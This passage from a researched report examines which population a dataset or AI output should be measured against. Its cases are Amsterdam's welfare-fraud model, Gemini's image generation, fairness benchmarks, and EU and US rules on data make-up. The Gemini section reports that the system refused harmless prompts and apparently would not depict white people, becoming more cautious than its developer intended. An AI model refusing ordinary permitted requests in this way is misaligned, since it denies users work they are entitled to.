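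The published accounts also disagree about whether the city could compare the model with human review. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the manual process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official description of the system, mentions a human check of every flagged application. Staff could also refer an unflagged one, but this oversight doesn't provide a separate human verdict on every application.

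Even on the favourable account, the city could not be sure that the model was fair. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The pilot's manager had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

### What a score of 0.56 could mean

The difference between the training data and ordinary applicants could explain why the model flagged too many people. The prior-odds correction gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. Suppose that half of the training records were investigation-worthy, that 7% of real applications are, and that nothing else differs. Suppose also that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data. A score of 0.56 means odds of about 1.27 to 1, so

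corrected odds = 1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what Smart Check's scores meant. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which includes their mistakes and leaves out the cases they missed. The city's Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients and other interested groups, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that base rate, the same score would mean about a 4% chance of fraud.

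The correction's usual assumption probably fails here too, because everyone in the training data had aroused suspicion, including the people not worth investigating. Most ordinary applicants had not, so they might get lower scores. If the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants had carried over unchanged to a population with a 7% base rate, about 89% of its flags would have been wrong. The share in the pilot was probably lower, since the model did about as well as caseworkers.

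### Why the errors changed direction

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low, and the base-rate problem supports this. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. But a low threshold doesn't explain why the extra errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, who had been less likely than men and non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged by the first model.

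Chance could account for part of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the reported difference would mean that about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. The 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from about 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1, or no difference. More wrong flags would make the interval narrower. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference between Dutch and immigrant applicants, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial.

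Overcorrection is a plausible reason for the reversal by nationality, because it would push errors towards Dutch applicants. The tests before the pilot might not have revealed it. Experts had reinvestigated only the applications the first model flagged. If the city tested the reweighted model on the same applications, nobody had reinvestigated those only the new model flagged. Many of these would have come from Western applicants, and mistakes about them could have gone uncounted until the pilot.

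But overcorrection by nationality doesn't explain the reversal by sex well, because reweighting had left men's disadvantage roughly unchanged in the tests. Something else probably changed between the tests and the pilot.

The applicants may have changed between the test and the pilot. The test applications dated from the pandemic and the pilot's from 2023, so the 15 features may have related differently to sex, nationality and errors. The city could check part of this by comparing the features in the two sets.

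The investigators' standards may also have changed. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator decides that the application didn't need investigating. These decisions were subjective, and they had consequences in the pilot but not in the earlier trial. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, which would make sense if staff judged those groups' applications differently, but could also be a coincidence.

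The evidence therefore supports a low threshold as a cause of the excess flags, but it doesn't show what caused the reversal. The test records are also imperfect. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those it had published, although the overall result was the same.

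### What a random sample would have shown

A random audit would have given the city the reference it lacked. Investigators would examine applications picked at random, regardless of their score or a caseworker's suspicions. The results would show how often applications in each group needed investigating, how many of those the model missed, and what a score of 0.56 meant in practice. They would also help distinguish the two versions of the invented example, because the groups' error rates would be equal in one and different in the other.

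Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Algorithm Register mentions a random sample for Smart Check. The training data came from past investigations, and the trial before the pilot covered only flagged applications. However, Meuwese and colleagues describe random samples as a regular supplement to hand-made risk profiles when Dutch municipalities re-examine people who already receive benefits. An expert committee that examined Rotterdam's model recommended using random samples alongside algorithmic and manual selection.

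Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every welfare applicant. Records of those visits would have avoided the bias that comes from investigating only applicants who seem suspicious, but they would have been at least 12 years old when work on Smart Check began, and home visits don't uncover every kind of error.

Comparing groups would have required a much larger sample than setting a threshold. With 1,000 random applications and a true rate of 7%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is good enough for setting a threshold. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 6% and 8%, the city would need about 2,500 applications from each group. That is more than three times the size of the whole pilot.

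A smaller audit could still have estimated the missed cases. If the model flagged 300 of 1,600 applications, investigators could examine all 300 and a random tenth of the other 1,300. Each case they found among those 130 would represent about ten cases in the 1,300. The estimate would be rough, but the city would no longer have to treat every unflagged application as correct.

A random sample wouldn't fix subjective labels, because investigators who held one group to a stricter standard would do the same in the sample. To detect this, the city could have two people judge each file independently, with the applicant's nationality hidden where possible, and measure how often they agreed.

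One can also object to investigating people whom nobody suspects, especially when an investigation can delay payments they need. The city could have avoided such delays by using its earlier trial, in which reinvestigations had no consequences for applicants. Adding randomly chosen unflagged applications to that trial would have taken staff time and intruded somewhat on the applicants' privacy, but it wouldn't have put anyone's benefit at risk.

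After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. A 2024 draft of Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a letter to the city council, lists as a safeguard that a second person checks every decision on an application. This can catch individual mistakes, but two colleagues with the same habits may overlook the same people. A random audit would be as useful for checking the caseworkers as it would have been for checking the model.

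## Which mix of people should generated images show

Amsterdam could have measured how many applications from each group needed investigating, but there is no comparable outcome to measure when someone asks an image generator for "a nurse". A picture of a male nurse is as correct as a picture of a female one. Across millions of pictures, though, the system will show some mix of people, and the best mix depends partly on what the pictures are for and what impression they ought to leave. Choosing a reference distribution is therefore partly a question of values.

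### Four references for "a nurse"

The easiest option is to leave the mix that the training pictures produce, so that the company makes no deliberate decision about anyone's race or sex. But pictures from the internet show the nurses whom people chose to photograph, caption and publish, so they reflect the habits of advertisers and picture editors and are not a representative sample of nurses. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which generators tended to draw doctors as men and nurses as women. A generator can also exaggerate a skew in its training pictures. If 88% of the nurses in them are women and it always draws the most typical nurse, all of its nurses will be women.

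Anyone can check current employment figures, and pictures that matched them would give viewers a roughly accurate idea of who does the job, which matters in a textbook or a news report. However, the prompt doesn't name a country, and the share of men in nursing and the racial mix vary between countries. The figures can also reflect past discrimination, as the file of engineers hired in 1960 does, and a generator that matched them would keep repeating the results of that discrimination.

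If images show groups in equal shares, nobody would conclude from the images that a job is closed to people like them, which is a good reason to use equal shares in a careers brochure. But someone must choose which groups to include. Giving seven racial categories about 14% each would match few real workforces, and adding an eighth would change every share. Equal shares can also hide real inequality, because evenly mixed pictures of a profession that still excludes people suggest that it no longer does.

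The last option is to show the mix of people the user has in mind. This is the best option in principle because the picture is for the user, who may be illustrating a story set in Manila or a leaflet for a hospital in Leeds. But the user's purpose is rarely clear from a two-word prompt. A system could guess it from the user's language or location, but it would then be stereotyping the user.

The choice visibly affects even a small set of pictures. The shares below are invented, and the last column assumes the system draws each nurse independently.

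| Reference | Women among pictured nurses | Chance that four pictures include both sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 95% | 19% |
| Employment in country A | 88% | 40% |
| Employment in country B | 65% | 81% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 88% |

A user can't tell from four pictures which reference the developer chose. Even with accurate figures for country A, most users would see four nurses of the same sex.

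It is sensible to follow the user's wording first, then any facts the prompt implies, and to use a general rule only when the prompt leaves the matter open. In those open cases, a developer can guess less by offering a choice. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) points to Google's translation service, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence whose pronoun has no gender. An image generator could similarly show a varied set and let the user pick, but it would still need a rule for users who ask for a single picture.

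### How a diversity instruction works

Changing the mix in a trained generator is expensive, so developers often change the prompt instead. Extra words shift the images because the generator has learned which pictures go with which words. The system may add a fixed phrase to every request, or a language model may rewrite the request before it reaches the generator. "A group of nurses" could become "a group of nurses from diverse racial groups". For a single nurse, the system could insert a randomly chosen sex and race, which would let the developer set the share of each exactly.

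This rebalances the output rather than the training records, and it has the weakness of any rebalancing that ignores why a skew exists. A fixed phrase doesn't depend on the subject of the picture, so it changes the mix of people shown as the Founding Fathers of the United States just as it does for nurses. The Founding Fathers were all white men, so their skew is natural and a picture that removes it is false.

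Many prompts fall between these cases. Nearly all the nurses in a British military hospital in 1916 were women, but a male orderly in the background would not be an error. To depict such a scene accurately, a generator would need a rough estimate of the mix of people who were there. No single rule works for every prompt, because always diversifying gets the Founding Fathers wrong and never diversifying leaves the stereotyped images of nurses unchanged.

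### Gemini in February 2024

Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and Gizmodo (2024) also reported an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google turned the feature off, and Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the decision on 23 February in a company post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

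Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid earlier generators' failures, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures, and wanted it to suit users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

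By this account, the tuning to show a range of people did not make exceptions for prompts that clearly should not show a range, and the model became more cautious over time than Google intended, refusing harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any particular group.

The account fits the public examples, but it is the company's own and short on detail. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning consisted of added instructions, further training or both. His distinction between dog walkers and historical figures is sound, but it doesn't settle how varied the dog walkers should be.

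Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company would change its structure, product guidelines and launch procedures, and would test its products more thoroughly. Google began restoring the generation of people in August 2024, with a newer image model.

### Measuring the cost to accuracy

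Wan and colleagues built a test called DoFaiR to measure how often diversity instructions make generated images historically inaccurate. They had the language model GPT-4o list historical events and a type of participant in each. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about the participants' race or sex, and GPT-4o used these passages to record which groups were present and which was in the majority. The final set had 600 entries on race and 156 on sex. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% correct.

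The researchers asked two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, to show the faces of representative participants, both without a diversity instruction and with each of two instructions from earlier research. One instruction asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups), and the other added that anyone could have the role, whatever their race or sex. An automatic classifier sorted each face into one of seven racial categories and one of two sexes.

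The main score is the share of categories that a picture gets right, by including a group that was present or leaving out one that wasn't. Suppose everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture has two racial groups too many, so five of the seven categories are right and the score is 71%.

| DALL-E 3, entries on race | Categories right | Surplus racial groups per picture |
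|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Any race can have the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "Diverse racial groups", with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Any race can have the role, with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

DALL-E 3's score fell by about eight percentage points with either instruction. Stable Diffusion's fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other. Wan and colleagues also compared DALL-E 3's pictures entry by entry. They found that 54.7% of the race cases became more diverse with an instruction, and 63.8% of those became less factual, so about 35% of all race cases became both more diverse and less factual. For sex, the share was about 26%.

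The instructions may not have caused all these changes, because a generator produces a different image each time. But the average scores also fell, so chance can't explain the whole pattern.

Even without an instruction, DALL-E 3's pictures had an average of 1.3 racial groups too many. Classifier errors may explain some of that surplus, since misclassifying one white face as Latino or Middle Eastern adds a group. The comparison between instructions is more reliable than the absolute scores. The main score also ignores proportions, so a picture of the Founding Fathers with one woman would get the same score as one that was half women.

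Both generators are old, so these figures don't describe current ones. But any system that applies the same instruction to every subject can make this mistake, and a generator that follows instructions more faithfully might make it more often.

### Looking up the facts first

The proposed repair adds a step before image generation. A program searches Wikipedia for the people in the prompt, a language model infers from the results who was present, and the system adds this to the prompt along with the diversity instruction. With this step, DALL-E 3 got more categories right under either instruction than it had with no instruction.

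Wan and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. When the language model relied on its memory instead of Wikipedia, the score was 66.1% with one instruction and 60.9% with the other. Telling it to think step by step gave 64.8% and 62.9%. In some of those cases, the model correctly inferred that only men had taken part but still followed the diversity instruction and planned a picture that included women. The system needed to give the fact priority over the instruction as well as infer it correctly.

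The results probably overstate how well the repair works. It searches Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that the researchers used to write the answer key, so it can draw on much the same passages, including any that are wrong. It may do worse on events that Wikipedia covers badly. The test also contains only historical prompts, so it can't show whether "a nurse" would still produce a varied set of people after the repair. Still, looking up the facts is the right kind of correction, because it treats the historical mix as a factual question.

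### Do language models recognise when groups differ?

A system that looks up facts still has to recognise which prompts need them. Language models often make that judgement, since they rewrite many of the prompts. Wang and colleagues, who begin their paper with Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis, tested the underlying ability to tell when to distinguish between groups, using 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. For example, a synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. In the other half, the groups should be treated the same.

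They separate questions of fact from questions of value. They exclude tests such as completing "The woman worked as..." because it is unclear whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be. The image prompt "a nurse" is ambiguous in the same way. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models they reviewed, 32 gave models better scores for treating all groups alike.

They use two scores:

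difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where treatment should be equal).

A model that always treated groups alike would score 0 on difference awareness. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right group in 900 of the 1,000 questions that call for picking one, would score 0.90 on difference awareness but only 0.47 on contextual awareness.

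Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, had nearly perfect results on older fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but no better at recognising differences. Telling a model to be unbiased lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case. With such a prompt, some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation denied any difference. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make more of them where they didn't belong.

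Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the value questions to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They tried asking the model to reconsider its answer, usually with a request to avoid bias. They also tried a two-step method in which the model decides whether group membership matters before answering. The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness.

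| Subject of the questions | Direct answer | After reconsidering (average of three prompts) | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. The two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and subject, but on some subjects it also made the model draw distinctions too readily. On affirmative action, the published scores imply that GPT-5.6 Luna's success on the questions that call for equal treatment fell from about 44% to 14%. In the first step, it had classified group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, when the correct figure was 50%. Supplying the correct decision for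 that step raised its overall accuracy on affirmative action from 52% to 86%, but helped much less for the harmful assumptions and offensive phrases.

The "correct" answers here are value judgements. One affirmative action question, for example, is whether there should be a special effort to recruit more Black Americans as university teachers. The listed answer is yes, because they are under-represented in that job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer no without having overlooked any fact, and would be marked as failing to recognise a difference. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest that people use only the question sets whose values they share. Their factual questions are more relevant to historical pictures, but Zhang and colleagues left those out.

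### The US government's purchasing rules

The Gemini pictures also influenced federal policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions, including historical ones. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

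Supporters argue that the government shouldn't pay for systems that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order says that Washington should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but has a duty as a buyer. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, presented the rules as a way to increase trust in AI.

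Critics have attacked the rules for different reasons. On the day of the signing, Axios (2025) wrote that companies would have to consider the administration's whims when making decisions about content. Hickok (2026) objected that the rules were too weak because they let vendors evaluate themselves and put existing contracts under little scrutiny. Both could be right, since officials can still enforce a vague standard selectively even if vendors mostly check their own compliance.

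Vought's instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), required contract terms on both principles and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Although false pictures helped to prompt the order, the instructions set firm requirements only for language models. For image generators, agencies should use them to decide what documents to request "where practicable", so it is unclear how strictly the rules apply to a chatbot that also makes pictures, as Gemini did.

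The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, has since softened the wording. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of the draft contract clause, including the phrase "unbiased AI principles". The final clause mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. It requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

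The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, formal rulemaking will follow. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. In a 20 October memo, it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied model contract language for both principles, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

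A duty to be factual makes clear which people to show for the Founding Fathers, but not for "a nurse". The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" among the practices it opposes, which could count against a rule that shows each group equally often. Yet the mix in the training pictures also results from choices, first by the people who published them and then by the developers who selected them. Matching employment figures requires choosing which country's figures to use. The order lets companies meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing such judgements, for example by publishing the standing instructions they give a model. If a company published its rule for open prompts, buyers could see which mix it had chosen and ask for a different one.

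## What laws and standards ask of a dataset's make-up

The US purchasing rules cover what a model produces. European law on AI, American law on clinical trials and a set of voluntary recommendations for health data cover the records behind a model or a drug, and they are more specific about the reference population. All three compare a dataset with the people the product is for, but none sets a required share for any group.

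| Rule | Reference | Left to judgement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | The people on whom the system will be used, in their setting | How close a match is close enough | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US law on trial enrolment | US patients likely to use the product | Which statistics to use, and when to depart from them | Apparently no start date |
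| STANDING Together | The intended-use population, plus groups at risk of harm | Which groups to examine, and how many records they need | Voluntary |

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest data rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as deciding who can get public benefits. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current version of Article 10, which contains these rules.

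Providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it into use or on the market, must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also identify "data gaps or shortcomings" that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The Act does not define these gaps by their cause, so its phrase covers more than "data gap" has meant so far in this report. For example, the faithful set has only about four receptor-negative men, which could count as a shortcoming in a tool for both sexes even though the share of men is right.

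The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A set of skin images that suits clinics in one European city might therefore be inadequate for a tool sold in another.

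None of these rules requires equal group shares, because the people on whom a system is used are rarely divided equally. But Article 10 doesn't forbid collecting extra records from a small group. Providers can meet its standard with a combination of datasets, and their duty to deal with bias may give them a reason to add a dataset of such records.

The word "sufficiently" is harder to interpret because the Act has no numerical threshold like the 0.8 that researchers use with the participation-to-prevalence ratio. It also doesn't specify whether "representative" means the right proportions or enough records from each group. The first reading would require 89 men, and the second perhaps several hundred. Article 10 partly supports the second reading, because it also requires providers to assess the quantity of data they need.

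Because providers define the purpose, they can also narrow the reference population. A company with almost no data on men could sell its tool for women only, which is the selective deployment that Vandersluis and Savulescu defend. But Article 9 requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee a hospital running the tool on all its breast cancer patients, including men.

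### Sensitive data and the July 2026 amendment

To find out whether a dataset is missing people from a group, a developer usually needs to know who belongs to that group. EU law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not age or sex. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it.

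Article 4a also covers deployers, meaning the organisations that use a system, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk. They may process sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on the exception must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
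- They restrict re-use, control access and protect people's identities.
- They give no other party access to the data.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- They record why they needed the data.

A developer looking for missing groups can often meet the first condition. A census table gives an ethnic group's share of the population but not its share of a hospital's file, and synthetic records made from the file would have the same gaps. The deletion rule could cause more trouble. Amsterdam's correction worked in tests, but the bias changed direction in the pilot. A developer who deleted data on ethnic origin after a successful test would have to collect it again to investigate such a reversal.

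The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, had objected to an earlier version. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, they supported a wider exception in principle, because uncorrected bias can also put people at risk. But the European Commission's proposal had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others. They wanted the strict test for everyone and the exception limited to sufficiently serious harms. They also asked the Commission to give examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using sensitive data, and to clarify whether the newly covered organisations would have to look for bias.

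The final text addresses most of these concerns. It restores the strict test, gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, and clarifies that the wider exception creates no duty. A hospital using a tool that isn't high-risk may therefore check whether the tool works poorly for an ethnic group, but Article 4a doesn't require it to. The text lists the kinds of harm that qualify, but not how serious they must be.

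### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

Article 4a already applies, so providers can use it to prepare, but Article 10 does not apply yet. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2028 date would apply to a breast cancer tool that counts as a high-risk medical device.

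Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can limit Article 10 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, and has until August 2027 to specify the details. It is therefore not yet certain how much of Article 10 will apply to medical devices.

Parliament and the Council said that late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, regulators presume that providers who follow it comply with the requirements it covers. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, a standard on quality management, as published. But the standards on bias and dataset quality, which matter most for a dataset's make-up, are still unfinished.

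DIN, the German standards body, lists an English draft of the bias standard, prEN 18283, dated November 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The standard's scope includes bias that is unwanted under the provider's and deployer's own specification, which suggests that they will still have to choose the reference. DIN's page on the dataset standard, prEN 18284, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, describes planned metrics for representativeness and completeness. These could make "sufficiently" more precise, but a metric still needs a population to compare the data with.

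To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible for the standards, decided that drafts can skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version, so the first editions may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

The standards may also give little help with sensitive data. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport explained that the working group he convenes had not standardised the original exception because it was a permission and not a requirement. The group also didn't know how to standardise terms such as "strictly necessary", which Article 4a keeps.

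### US rules for trials and medical AI

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 requires the sponsors of certain drug and device studies to submit a "diversity action plan". The plan must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justify them and explain how the sponsor will meet them. Under FDA's draft guidance, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024), the goals should reflect US patients who have the disease and would be expected to use the product.

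Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment* reports that sponsors would have to justify goals that differ from the disease's estimated prevalence or incidence in the relevant population. Prevalence and incidence can also be grounds for a waiver, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Diversity Action Plan Guidance* (2024), though the FDA expected to grant few.

In a breast cancer trial with 500 participants, a goal based on incidence would be only four or five men. Pink Sheet reads the draft as meaning that sponsors may need to over-enrol some groups. The draft's discussion of broader entry criteria also refers sponsors to the agency's 2020 guidance on male breast cancer.

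The duty covers only studies that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, which was due by 26 June 2025. AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials* reports that the agency took down the draft after President Trump's executive order on diversity programmes. According to the trial-services vendor Decentrialz, work on the guidance restarted under a court order but missed the deadline, and different guidance effectively replaced the draft.

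That guidance came out in December 2025. It recommends that enrolment reflect the intended-use population by age, sex, race and ethnicity but doesn't require action plans, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025). The agency issued it under a 2017 law, so it probably doesn't start the 180-day period. The 2022 requirement is therefore still law, but sponsors apparently don't have to follow it yet. Despite the change in politics, both documents compare participants with the patients likely to use the product.

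In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for medical AI. Under these principles, training and test data should represent the intended patients and include enough people from relevant groups. The test data should also be independent of the training data. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to explain how their data represent the intended patients and to report performance by subgroup. Both documents are recommendations, so manufacturers can propose another approach.

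### The STANDING Together recommendations

All these comparisons depend on a record of who is in the dataset and who is missing. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024, set out what those records should contain for health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*).

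The organisers used a Delphi process, in which participants vote on draft items, comment on them and vote again on revised versions. The first online round had 194 participants, the second had 106, and a third, on a single late addition, had 71. These rounds helped to improve the wording but removed no items, since dropping one required at least 75% of voters to want it excluded. A group of 26 people then made the final selection at a two-day meeting in Birmingham in June 2023, where each item needed 70% support. They removed three items and added one, which left 29.

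Eighteen of the items are for curators, the people who create a dataset and make it available. Curators should describe the groups in the dataset, name any they know are missing and explain why they are missing. Alderman and colleagues separate groups that are irrelevant to the dataset's purpose, such as adults in a collection of children's X-rays, from groups that are absent for structural reasons, such as people with impaired mobility, who may be less able to attend a trial's screening appointment. This is close to the distinction between a natural skew and a data gap.

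Curators should also report:

- how many people have "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" recorded for a trait
- whether some groups have more missing information than others, and why
- where the collection process may have excluded people
- which records are synthetic or altered, and which labels could be biased.

If one ethnic group has fewer scans, for instance, the curator should report the likely causes as well as the number of scans. The group may have trouble getting care, live near hospitals with different practices, or get fewer referrals because a risk calculator uses ethnicity.

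The other 11 items are for data users, such as developers. These users should decide in advance which groups may be at risk of harm, justify their choice of data for the population the tool is meant to serve, and report any under-representation. They should publish the tool's performance for each group, with its uncertainty, and explain any method they used to change that performance. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse statistical fairness methods, because research on their validity is still under way. Users should also report how the dataset's original purpose differs from that of their tool.

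The recommendations don't set a minimum number of records or prescribe a source for the reference figures. They are meant to prompt questions, not serve as a checklist, although a regulator or funder could make them compulsory. Curators and users who can't meet an item should explain why, so a curator who doesn't know why a group is absent can say so instead of guessing.

### A worked record for the breast cancer dataset

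A short record can cover the main decisions about a skew. The example below is for the dataset of 10,000 breast cancer cases, ten of them in men. The clinic details are invented, but the national figures are the estimates that Zaaijer and Groen cite.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict oestrogen-receptor status from images of newly diagnosed tumours, for men and women in US hospitals |
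| Reference | New US cases of invasive breast cancer, because doctors will use the tool once, at diagnosis |
| Source | National estimates of 2,790 men and 310,720 women a year, so 0.89% are men |
| Observed difference | 10 men, against about 89 expected. Chance can't explain a difference this large |
| Explanation | Data gap: 18 of the 20 clinics enrolled only women |
| Evidence | The clinics' written entry rules. The two clinics that enrolled everyone supplied 1,120 patients, including all ten men (0.89%) |
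| Correction | Ask the 18 clinics for records of their male patients from the same period, probably about 80 men. Seek more men for training and testing, then weight the data back to 0.89% men when calibrating. Give no predictions for men until tests support them |
| Remaining doubt | There may be a second cause. The national estimates leave out undiagnosed men. Even 90 men would include only four or five with receptor-negative tumours |

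Most clinics' entry rules excluded men, and the two clinics that admitted them help to show whether those rules account for the whole shortage. If only two of their 1,120 patients had been men, something else, such as referral practices, would probably be keeping men out as well. But ten were men, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%, so a smaller second cause could go unnoticed.

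If the developer couldn't get the entry rules or the figures for each clinic, the explanation should read "unknown". Before anyone changed the mix, the developer would ask the clinics how they recruited patients.
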